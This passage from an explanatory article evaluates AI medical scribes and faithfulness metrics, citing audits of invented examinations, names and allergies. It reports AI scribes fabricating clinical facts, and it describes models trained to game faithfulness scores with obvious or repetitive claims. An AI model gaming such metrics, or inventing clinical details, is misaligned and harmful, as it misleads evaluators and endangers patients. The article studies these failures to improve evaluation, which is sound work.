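Suki's researchers want evaluators to check notes sentence by sentence for specific errors. Kevin Wang, the company's chief medical officer, gives the example of a note that confuses latent tuberculosis, in which the patient still carries the infection, with tuberculosis that treatment has cured. The two require different medication, and a score for overall accuracy could easily miss the mistake. A sentence-by-sentence check would be much better at catching it, but would still pass note B, which leaves out the chest pain. To find that omission, a reviewer has to go through the call and check that each fact appears in the note.

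### What ratings can detect

Ratings did pick up poor notes in Reddy and colleagues' study. The AI scribes' notes on the noisy recording averaged about 2 out of 5 per item. Six raters scored each case, and the study compared groups of notes, so much of the disagreement between individuals would have averaged out. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI tends to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language, which can mask omissions". That may be true in general, but the largest deficit across the five cases was in thoroughness, so these raters noticed that things were missing.

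Foo and colleagues' study suggests that ratings of content can be fairly reliable when raters know what happened. Their three GPs watched the video of each consultation before scoring the notes. The table gives the reliability of the three raters' average score for eight of the ten items:

| Item | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.88 |
| Accurate | 0.75 |
| Succinct | 0.71 |
| Useful | 0.58 |
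| Organized | 0.45 |
| Internally consistent | 0.44 |
| Comprehensible | 0.17 |
| Synthesized | 0.08 |

By the formula in the previous section, a reliability of 0.88 for three raters implies about 0.7 for one. That is far higher than the roughly 0.25 for a single physician's total score in Lyons and colleagues' study, where raters did not see the charts. The comparison slightly favors Foo and colleagues because their coefficient ignores differences in strictness between raters. Their sample is also small, with 20 notes on four consultations. Still, the two most reliable items are the ones that raters need the source to score, which is encouraging for detecting omissions.

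van Buchem and colleagues' students, who listened to each recording before scoring, show a similar pattern. The median score for "thorough" was 4 for human summaries and 3 for unedited AI ones, and for "accurate" it was 5 and 4. The medians for "organized" and "internally consistent" were the same for both. One AI summary in the paper has the headings "Diagnosis" and "Treatment plan" with nothing under them, so it was tidy in a way that helped nobody.

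A hospital that has recordings would probably do better to have two or three people carefully score thoroughness and accuracy than to collect ten scores and add them up. It would still need a verified count of errors to learn which fact was missing and how much the omission mattered.

### Scoring clinical reasoning directly

The reliability of "synthesized" was 0.08 with three GPs, and the formula implies that a panel would need well over a hundred GPs to reach 0.80. Raters score this item on their general impression of the author's understanding, and they evidently form that impression in different ways.

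The Revised-IDEA tool, which medical educators developed for trainees' admission notes, scores specific parts of the reasoning instead. It awards up to ten points for an interpretive summary of the case, a *differential diagnosis* (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), an explanation of why the leading diagnosis is the most likely, and an explanation of the alternatives. Note A would score badly because it names angina without giving reasons for suspecting it and mentions no other possible cause of chest tightness. A count of facts would give it full marks because it states all ten facts from the telephone call. The tool could therefore reveal missing synthesis that a coverage score cannot.

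In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had 16 specialists try two AI scribes at a Veterans Affairs simulation center. The specialists saw actors playing patients, scored the scribes' notes on the ten-item form and then discussed them in focus groups. One neurologist complained that the scribes stated a single definite diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis, where a neurologist would hedge and list several others. The form should catch this kind of fault, but neurologists gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for "synthesized", the highest of the four specialties, so their scores alone would have suggested that the reasoning was good.

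However, a language model could learn to score well on the Revised-IDEA tool. For the patient with chest tightness, it could add that acid reflux is less likely because the pain comes on with exertion and eases with rest. That sentence would earn points and make medical sense. But if the GP never considered reflux, the note would describe thinking that never happened, like the examination in note C. One of the Norwegian clinicians in Engan and colleagues' study had this problem with a real scribe, which added interpretations the clinician did not fully stand behind. A recording cannot settle this, because doctors leave so much of their reasoning unspoken. The evaluator would have to ask the GP, preferably before the GP reads the draft.

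## An error count of three commercial AI scribes

Unlike a rating, an error count identifies the false sentence or the missing fact. In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes for mistakes. They found at least one mistake in 31.3% of the notes, and that a more lenient instruction to the reviewers would have raised the figure above 90%. The team works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI.

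The consultations involved no real patients. In 57 of them, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribes B and C received the audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced a detailed note and a short note for each consultation, so it supplied half of the notes.

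### How the count works

The team separated the search for errors from the decision about which ones to count. A language model, Claude Opus 5, first went through every note and its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for a different kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 suspected errors and rated 7,780 of them unimportant, which left 5,898.

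Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each remaining suspected error. Both had instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible, for example because the note had only paraphrased the conversation or because the mistake made no clinical difference. Both models upheld 423 suspected errors. They disagreed about 812, and a third model upheld 195 of those, for a total of 618 findings.

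There are fewer than 618 separate mistakes, because several passes could find the same one. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, grouping by similar wording, gave between 352 and 529.

The 31.3% figure avoids this double counting because each note counts once, however many findings it has. But a full note with one wrong allergy would count the same as a note like B, which never mentions the chest pain. None of the eleven targeted passes checked for generic or redundant text, so a note could contain a lot of it and still count as clean.

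### What the clinicians accepted

Two clinicians checked samples of the suspected errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician on the team judged 20 of 21 upheld findings to be genuine, and a clinician with no other role in the study judged 12 of 12 to be genuine. Because the samples were small, the lower bounds of the confidence intervals are about 77% and 76%.

The clinicians also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In one, the patient's rash faded under pressure, but the scribe had turned general teaching about meningitis into an observation that the rash did not fade, which is a warning sign of the disease.

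Altogether the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Either nearly all the suspected errors were real, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake. The samples can't show which, because they included no invented errors. If the clinicians were right, the panel missed many real errors when it rejected 1,697 suspected ones that it had rated highly important. The 31.3% figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of notes that contain something a doctor would want to correct.

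### Headings with nothing behind them

Many of the findings concern parts of the note that the scribe filled in even though the consultation provided no information for them. The table gives an example from each of five groups, along with the group's size.

| What the note recorded | What the consultation contained | Findings in group | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings, as observed | A telephone call | 42 | 10 |
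| Advice on the risks of aspirin | A question about whether a previous doctor had discussed them | 20 | 8 |
| An ECG performed in clinic that day | A plan to arrange one with reception | 32 | 11 |
| The patient's name | An inaudible name | 93 | 34 |
| Pain that began on August 9, 2026 | Pain that began "yesterday" | 44 | 17 |

These groups contain 231 of the 618 findings, or 37%. The telephone examinations are the closest match to note C. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, and Scribe C still produced a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues describe these entries as history rewritten as examination, so the description may be accurate, but the heading implies that a clinician saw the rash. A scribe's entry can include details specific to the patient, which makes it look much more like a real observation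 than the stock findings in doctors' templates.

The team could not calculate a rate from the ten consultations because it had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. The problem may also occur in in-person visits, but a transcript cannot confirm it because the clinician may have examined the patient without speaking.

If a scribe records a planned test as done, a colleague may see no need to do it, which is also the danger with note C's examination. In a related group of findings, a scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The panel upheld only 4.5% of the suspected errors in which a scribe wrote a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest share for any type, so the true number could be much higher.

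The invented identities are easier to spot, at least for someone who knows the patient. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, and another note described a man called John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. Fox and colleagues did not count how often a scribe left an unknown name blank, so their data don't show how likely a scribe is to invent one instead.

The largest group, 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication and includes both missing and invented facts. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible and the note listed an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

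### The diagnosis that disappeared

Scribe A had a different problem in 22 consultations, where it left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. For example, one clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis and explained what to do about it. The note included the advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would have to guess what the advice was for.

All 53 findings in this group came from Scribe A, in both its detailed and its short notes, so the cause is probably how that product structures its notes. But other scribes have had similar problems. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five scribes and found several notes that lacked a coherent assessment even though the clinician had explained the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning aloud.

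An evaluator has the best chance of catching this kind of missing synthesis, because the clinician said the diagnosis aloud, so the transcript contains the missing sentence.

### One change of instruction

To find out how much the count depended on the reviewers, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 suspected errors from 115 of the notes again. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same and changed only the instruction. The strict instruction had been to "default to REFUTED if you are uncertain". The lenient one was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

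| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The figure that rises from 9.3% to 79.0% is a share of suspected errors, not the scribes' error rate. The share of notes with errors, which ranges from 28% to 97%, is closer to what a hospital wants to know.

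The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the full panel had upheld, and 889 more, so the two standards agree on the clearest errors. Much of their disagreement seems to be about which problems matter rather than what the note contains. For example, the panel upheld 4% of the suspicions about text under the wrong heading and the lenient review upheld 89%, although the text's location was visible in both reviews. The panel's stricter standard might be more useful for estimating the danger to patients, and the lenient one for estimating how much editing doctors will have to do.

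Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, so the headline figure of one note in three also depends partly on the choice of model.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work at Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. On notes from 100 consultations, an AI judge that accepted only explicit statements gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. When the researchers told it to accept reasonable medical inferences and gave it reference data on drugs and diagnoses, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators had found a similar average rate, 10.4%, but they may not have flagged the same claims as the judge.

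Vachhani and colleagues argue that the lower rate is correct. They have a point, since a literal judge would mark sound inferences as hallucinations, as Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues' raters did. But their rules also allow stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. That phrase describes how the patient looked, which a normal pulse and blood pressure cannot establish. An evaluator who adopts these rules to protect sound reasoning would also accept some of the filler that makes notes empty.

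### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of Fox and colleagues' findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers.

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave the model transcripts of 14 simulated visits and compared its notes with experts' lists of the key facts. They counted an average of 23.6 errors per visit. ChatGPT-4 is an old, general chatbot, not a commercial scribe. Anderson and colleagues later tested their five scribes on the same simulated visits and fact lists, so the two studies are not independent evidence that omissions are the most common error.

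In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read the doctor's part in scripts based on 11 real visits, and two commercial scribes produced notes. The residents then found mistakes in 31 of the 44 notes (70%). That is more than double Fox and colleagues' rate but well within the range that a change of instruction produced, so the difference doesn't show that Biro and colleagues' scribes were worse.

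In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 draft notes from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 64, hallucinations in 41, misused material from the conversation in 33, and bias in four. If each report counts as one error, omissions were 45% of the total.

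| Study | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Checked notes against a list of key facts | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues | Reviewed notes on scripts they had read aloud | 83% and 54% for the two products |
| Anderson and colleagues | Checked notes against a list of key facts | 76% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Recalled their own visits | 45% |
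| Fox and colleagues | Ran twelve AI passes, then tried to refute the results | 23% |

The search method probably explains much of this. A reviewer with a list of 50 key facts has 50 chances to find an omission, but no prompt to look for an invented name. Only one of Fox and colleagues' eleven targeted passes was for missing facts, while most of the others were for things the note got wrong. AI models may also be worse at detecting missing facts than false ones, which the team investigates in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

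The strict panel reduced the share of omissions further, because it upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. If it had upheld both at the higher rate, omissions would have been about 44% of the findings. Fox and colleagues had a model examine why the panel rejected 40 of the suspected omissions. In 26 cases, the missing fact was unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note. In another ten, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Rejecting those ten is debatable, because a doctor who finds the allergy heading blank may not search the history for a mention of penicillin.

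Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce disagreements as large as those between the published audits. Their experiment supports this well for the overall error rate, but less well for the share of omissions. Changing the reviewer or the instruction moved that share only between 22% and 34%, far below 86%. The rest of the gap must come from how people searched, which consultations they used, or the scribes themselves. The scribes clearly matter, since Biro and colleagues' two products differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

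The audits' results are closer when both are expressed as a share of notes. Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two methods miss omissions for different reasons. The physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter an assessment. The AI models had the whole transcript, but the panel rejected most of the omissions the models flagged.

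Anderson and colleagues also scored their notes on the PDQI-9, so the ratings can be compared directly with the error counts. The worst scribe omitted or misreported 46% of the key facts and still averaged 32 out of 45, the lowest score. Among the other four, the scores were a poor guide to accuracy. The scribe with the fewest errors, at 17%, had the second-lowest score, 35, while the scribe with the highest score, 39, got 22% of the facts wrong.

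### What a buyer can learn from an error rate

The 31.3% rate could be too high for a scribe in normal use, because the products in the study had no patient record in which to look up a name or sex. The rate falls to 27.3% without the invented identities, and to 24.8% without the invented dates as well. A scribe connected to the hospital's record should avoid most of the identity errors, but the record might prevent other errors too, so 24.8% is not an estimate for such a product.

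The consultations that the team wrote lowered the overall rate of notes with a finding. Only 17% of the notes on them had one, compared with 37% of the notes on the other consultations. A more serious limitation is that the study had no human-written notes on the same consultations, so it can't show whether a scribe's note is better or worse than the one it replaces.

The error count also gives a buyer little basis for choosing among the three products. The rates were 21% for Scribe A, 40% for B and 42% for C, but Scribe A worked from a transcript and did not have to recognize speech. When the team removed the invented identities and dates, B's rate was higher than C's.

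NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no agreed standard for calculating it. A supplier can improve its rate by narrowing the definition of an error. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps.

An error rate can also mislead if readers mistake its unit. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that Ontario officials tested scribes from 20 vendors and found that 45% fabricated content and 30% produced incomplete notes or omissions. These are percentages of vendors, not of notes. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 scribes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.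 These results are worrying, but a clinic cannot use them to estimate how many of its own notes will have problems.

A published rate is therefore useful for comparing products only if the same reviewers applied the same instruction to notes on the same consultations. A hospital could do this itself, since Fox and colleagues released their method and spent only about $530 on AI models to check all 565 notes. It would need a large sample, because their 115 notes had a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It should also use both the strict and lenient instructions and be wary of any ranking that changes between them.

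A buyer can check for some of the worst faults without knowing an error rate. A clinic could stage ten telephone consultations with an AI scribe running, then read the examination sections of the notes. Those sections should be empty unless the doctor talked the patient through an examination.

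## Faithfulness metrics and the summary that says little

Clinicians can check a sample of notes, but a developer who changes a summarizer every week needs a score for every output. The usual score is faithfulness, which a program measures by splitting the document into claims and reporting the percentage that the source supports. Current programs do this about as well as clinicians do, but they would also give a score of 100% to note B, the telephone note that consists of generic phrases.

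### From shared words to supported claims

Earlier metrics did not assess claims. ROUGE, long the standard score for automatic summaries, measures the share of words in a human-written reference summary that also appear in the automatic one. If note A is the reference, note D contains 38 of its 44 words and scores 86%, even though it gets the penicillin allergy wrong. Matching words is a poor test of meaning. "Not allergic to penicillin" contains all three words of "Allergic to penicillin", while "Penicillin allergy" contains only one. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which proposes a way to evaluate discharge summaries, also states that ROUGE and similar scores often miss clinical nuance.

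ROUGE would at least have caught note B, which scores 5% because it shares only "by" and "and" with note A. But this works only if somebody has already written note A. ROUGE has also become less informative as summarizers have improved. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) report in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that language models now write so readably that ROUGE has saturated.

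Faithfulness metrics compare an output with its source, so they need no reference summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) does this with an entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. In one example, the source supports only the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary. When the model compared the two texts whole, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed from the source. The researchers then compared each summary sentence with each source sentence and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the low third score identifies the unsupported sentence.

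Deleting that sentence would raise the score to 0.985. Deletion is the right repair if the sentence was pure invention, but the score would rise just as much if the sentence had garbled a fact the reader needed.

Other metrics used a program that wrote questions about the summary, answered them once from the summary and once from the source, and counted the differences. Questions written from note B could only be about what note B contains, such as whether anyone discussed allergies. QuestEval, as Laban and colleagues explain, added a second set of questions written from the source. One of those might be which drug the patient is allergic to, and note B doesn't contain the answer. In theory, this makes QuestEval better at finding empty text than most later metrics, but it was unreliable in practice. Ramprasad and Wallace found that its scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected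 the false statements in a set of summaries.

Claim-level scoring became the standard way to measure faithfulness. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a sentence was often misleading. They split each text into *atomic facts*, short statements each containing one piece of information, and scored the text by the share of these facts that the source supported.

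FActScore breaks a text into short factual claims and measures the percentage that a chosen source supports. In tests on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so FActScore also introduces an automatic version, whose estimates were within two percentage points of the human ones.

General language models have since largely replaced the specialized entailment and question-answering models. *VERISCORE* (2024) checks only claims that describe a specific event or state, *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up that check, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of Min and colleagues' method. The basic arithmetic has changed much less than the models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses GPT-5 but still splits and counts claims as VERISCORE does.

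### A checker that reads the patient's record

The record being summarized may run to hundreds of notes, too many to compare with each sentence of the summary. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) solves this by splitting both the summary and the record into short statements. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the record. A language model then classifies the claim as supported, not supported, or not addressed by those statements.

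In one example, a summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, and the program found support for 27 of its 30 claims. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they did it because he needed a procedure. A busy doctor could easily miss an error like that, because the patient did have septic shock and doctors did intubate him.

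To test the program, the researchers checked two summaries of the hospital stay for each of 100 intensive care patients, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset of 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. Labeling a slightly larger preliminary version took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

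HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports the published finding that VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. According to *One note in three*, the 93.2% is for the program's best configuration and has a confidence interval from 92.3% to 94.0%.

The comparison favors the program because its 93.2% is agreement with the majority of three clinicians, a steadier target than the single clinician used for the 88.5%. If pairs of clinicians agree on 88.5% of statements, the three split two to one on about 17%, and the average clinician matches the majority on about 94%. That last figure slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, since each one's vote helps form the majority. The program and the average clinician are probably about equally good, which is still impressive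 for a check that takes no clinician time.

As with the Melbourne ratings, agreement is also easier to reach when most of the answers are the same. On the bile duct summary, a program that called every claim supported would have matched the checker's verdicts 90% of the time. The rare unsupported claims are harder to judge, and even clinicians disagreed about them. In the preliminary data from Chung and colleagues, pairs of clinicians agreed on only 34% of the claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so 34% is roughly what would result if they had split on nearly every such claim.

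The program did worse on summaries written by clinicians. They had talked to the patient and seen notes that were missing from the dataset, and much of what they wrote therefore had no support in the available record. If a doctor edits a draft to add something useful that the patient mentioned at the bedside, its faithfulness score falls even though the note is better.

### What notes A to D score

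The telephone call in the invented case established ten facts. These are the four notes' faithfulness scores:

| Note | Claims | Supported by the call | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B, generic phrases | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| C, generic phrases and an examination | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| D, wrong allergy | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Note B scores the same as the best note and higher than note D, even though the next doctor would learn nine things from note D that are not in note B. A better checker would not change this, because the call supports all six of note B's claims and even a perfect checker would give it 100%.

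How a program splits the text affects note D's score but not note B's. Note D scores 86% by sentence, because one of its seven sentences is false, and 90% by fact. Splitting its true statements more finely would raise the score further. Min and colleagues assume that every fact is equally important, and *OpenFActScore* keeps this assumption. The false allergy statement therefore lowers note D's score no more than a wrong age for the father's heart attack would.

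Splitting the text into separate claims can also hide vague or incomplete wording, which is a warning sign. Chung and colleagues checked whether each statement was definite enough to be true or false. They found that 19.8% of sentences taken directly from clinicians' summaries were not, mostly because they were vague or incomplete. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as separate claims, 0.4% of the claims failed. The rewriting makes statements easier to check, but it would also turn "History taken" into something like "The doctor took the patient's history", which is complete and true but still doesn't say what the history was.

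Faithfulness measures *precision*, and coverage measures *recall*. Precision depends only on what the writer chose to include, so a writer can raise it by including only the safest claims. Suppose a scribe's note has ten claims, nine of them correct, and there is an 80% chance that the scribe correctly heard the name of another drug. Adding the drug would lower the expected score from 90% to 89%, since 9.8 of 11 claims would be right on average. The next doctor would probably still want to know about the drug, preferably with a note that it is uncertain.

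The same incentive appears in the model-written biographies that Min and colleagues evaluated. Claims later in a biography were significantly less accurate than earlier ones, so a model that stopped sooner would have scored higher. ChatGPT also declined to answer 14% of the requests, and those refusals did not lower its score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score well because it often abstains or states fewer facts.

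### Scores that rise without new information

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a language model could raise its score in this way. They trained one version of a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements and another to repeat facts that were likely to be true. They also trained GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write biographies of the first kind. The last column gives the scores after a filter removed obvious and repeated claims.

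| Model and type of biography | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 has far less factual knowledge than Mistral, but after it learned to write biographies containing almost no information, they scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. The researchers also took good biographies, made about half of the true claims false, and added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these added sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

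The effect was smaller on medical questions because ordinary answers already scored 83.4%, compared with 83.6% for obvious ones. This near-tie is similar to the tie between notes A and B. After filtering, ordinary answers scored 71.3% and obvious ones 4.2%.

These models were trained to exploit the score, so their behavior does not show that commercial scribes exploit it too. But a developer who repeatedly picks the version with the highest faithfulness score could unintentionally push a product in the same direction.

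Ramprasad and Wallace found a different weakness in the checkers. They tested six metrics by adding a stock phrase with no factual content to each summary. For SummaC and three specialized models, this raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. These four metrics gave the phrase alone a score more than 0.2 higher, on average, than the summary it replaced.

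Adding true but irrelevant sentences from the source also raised most metrics' scores for inaccurate summaries. This is less surprising than the effect of the stock phrases, because each true sentence increases the share of supported claims. With one more true sentence, note D would have ten of its eleven claims supported, and its score would rise from 90% to 91% with the allergy still wrong. The stock phrases should not have raised scores, since the source did not support anything in them. The specialized models had apparently learned to associate certain wording with accurate summaries.

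The sixth metric was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model instructed to judge whether the summary was consistent with the source. The stock phrases hardly affected its judgments. This is a good reason to prefer such models as checkers, but it would not help with note B, whose claims are short, clear and supported.

A general model also uses its own knowledge when it checks a summary. When Ramprasad and Wallace altered the source so that it contradicted well-known facts, the model sometimes preferred a summary that was true in the real world to one that matched the source. This happened in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. Similarly, a checker might accept a note that gives the usual dose of a drug when the patient takes an unusual one.

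### Three repairs, tried on note B

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop short or trivial text from scoring so well. The table applies three of them to the four notes, with ten claims as the expected length. The filter in the last row removes any statement that would be true of most patients or consultations.

| Score | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 100% | 100% | 75% | 90% |
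| With a penalty for short notes | 100% | 51% | 58% | 90% |
| F1 at K | 100% | 75% | 67% | 90% |
| With a filter for generic claims | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

**A penalty for short output.** Jiang and colleagues note that metrics based on precision often include some form of length penalty. One possible form comes from BLEU, a word-overlap score for machine translation. If a document makes n claims and the evaluator expects at least K, its faithfulness is multiplied by

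exp(1 − K/n) when n is less than K.

Note B has six claims, so with K set to ten the multiplier is exp(1 − 10/6), or 0.51. This correctly puts note B well below note D. But note C now scores higher than note B, because its two invented examination findings make it longer and so reduce its penalty.

A fixed length also suits some consultations better than others. If a patient calls about a repeat prescription and only four facts are worth recording, a perfect note would score 22%.

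**Combining precision and recall.** *VERISCORE* uses a score called F1 at K, which it takes from an earlier metric, SAFE. Let S be the number of supported claims. Precision P is S divided by all the claims in the document, and recall R is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is then

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R),

or zero if the source supports nothing. For note B, P is 1 and R is 6/10, which gives 0.75. Note C falls to 0.67, because only supported claims count toward recall. This is better than the length penalty, since inventing an examination no longer helps.

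This measure of recall is weak because it counts how many true claims a document makes, regardless of which claims they are. Note B would score 100% if it had four more phrases of the same kind. It could also score 100% unchanged, because VERISCORE sets K to the median number of claims in all the responses under comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. If most of the notes were like note B, K would be six, and note B would have perfect recall.

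VERISCORE's restriction to specific events and states might help, but it is hard to predict how a program would apply it to note B. "Investigations arranged" describes an event, but a strict program could still reject all six phrases as too vague, reducing the score to zero, while a lenient one would accept them all.

**Weighting claims by how informative they are.** Jiang and colleagues start from a list of statements that are true of nearly every subject. For a biography, these might be that the person exists and is a person. The weight of a claim c is

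w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is the list and P is the probability that c is true if the statements on the list are. A claim that is almost certain from the start gets a weight near zero, and a surprising one gets a large weight. If 98% of notes could truthfully include "History taken", its weight is 0.02. If one patient in a hundred had a father with a heart attack at 52, that fact would have a weight of 4.6.

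Weights alone would not fix the score. If an evaluator calculated the weighted share of claims that the source supports, note B would still get 100%, because all its claims are true, however little they weigh. Jiang and colleagues instead use the weights to choose which claims to check. Their program picks the set with the greatest total weight, never includes two claims when one implies the other, and drops claims that follow from the list. With a list suited to consultations, the program would drop every claim in note B, and the note would presumably score zero, as GPT-2's obvious biographies nearly did.

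Of the three repairs, only this one deals with generic text directly, and padding would not defeat it. It would also catch repetition within a note, but not a paragraph pasted from last week's note, because the program compares claims only within one document.

A claim can be important without being informative. "No known allergies" is true of most patients, so a list of generic statements for clinical notes might well include it. The filter would then remove the one false claim in note D, and the note would score 100%. If the evaluator used weights without the filter, the error would still barely lower the score. For example, if the allergy claim had a weight of 0.2 and each of the other nine had a weight of 3, note D would score 99%.

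The filter could also hide the invented examination in note C, since normal heart sounds and clear lungs are common findings. Note C would still get a bad score, but for being empty, and nobody would learn that the examination never took place. Many of the dangerous errors in clinical notes are false reports that something is normal, and this method classes such claims as uninformative. An evaluator would do better to check every claim for support first, then use the filter only to measure how informative the note is.

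Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that metrics prioritize the source's core content. That is the right idea for note B, but someone first has to decide what the core content is. An evaluator who has a list of the ten facts from the call can simply count how many are in the note, which is a coverage score.

### What a high score is good for

Faithfulness metrics don't detect omissions, and their developers say so plainly, so it is unfair to blame the metrics when a reader mistakes "100% faithful" for "a good summary". Min and colleagues write that their score measures precision but not recall, and Chung and colleagues list errors of omission among the things their program does not address.

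The metrics are fairly good at finding what they are meant to find. Note C is the best example of the four notes. Its examination findings look entirely normal, but a faithfulness check lowers its score by 25 points and identifies the two sentences responsible. The check needs no special knowledge of telephone consultations to do this, because nothing in the call supports those sentences.

The list of unsupported claims is more useful than the percentage because someone can act on it. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a program checks each fact in a medical answer, rewrites the false ones, and checks again, up to three times. Rewriting is safer than deleting. Deleting the allergy statement from note D would raise the note's faithfulness score from 90% to 100%. Correcting the statement to a penicillin allergy would produce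 the same score but help the next doctor much more.

Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use their scores to accept, reject or revise a draft before a clinician sees it. That is sensible for removing drafts with invented content, but it would be a poor way to choose between drafts. A system that generated notes A and B and kept the more faithful one would have to choose at random, because the two are equally faithful.

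Faithfulness scores may also vary little among current scribes. *One note in three* cites a study, by researchers connected to a vendor, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, more than 98% of the sentences in a typical note would be faithful. The same doctors judged that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the notes had left out. Eliminating hallucinations would raise a scribe's score by less than two percentage points and could leave all of those omissions in place.

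## Metrics that count what a summary leaves out

Note B, the telephone note made up of generic phrases, scores 100% for faithfulness but 0% for coverage. To calculate coverage, an evaluator looks in the note for each fact on a list, here the ten facts from the call. The four notes score as follows:

| Note | Facts found | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
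| B, generic phrases | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| C, generic phrases and an examination | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
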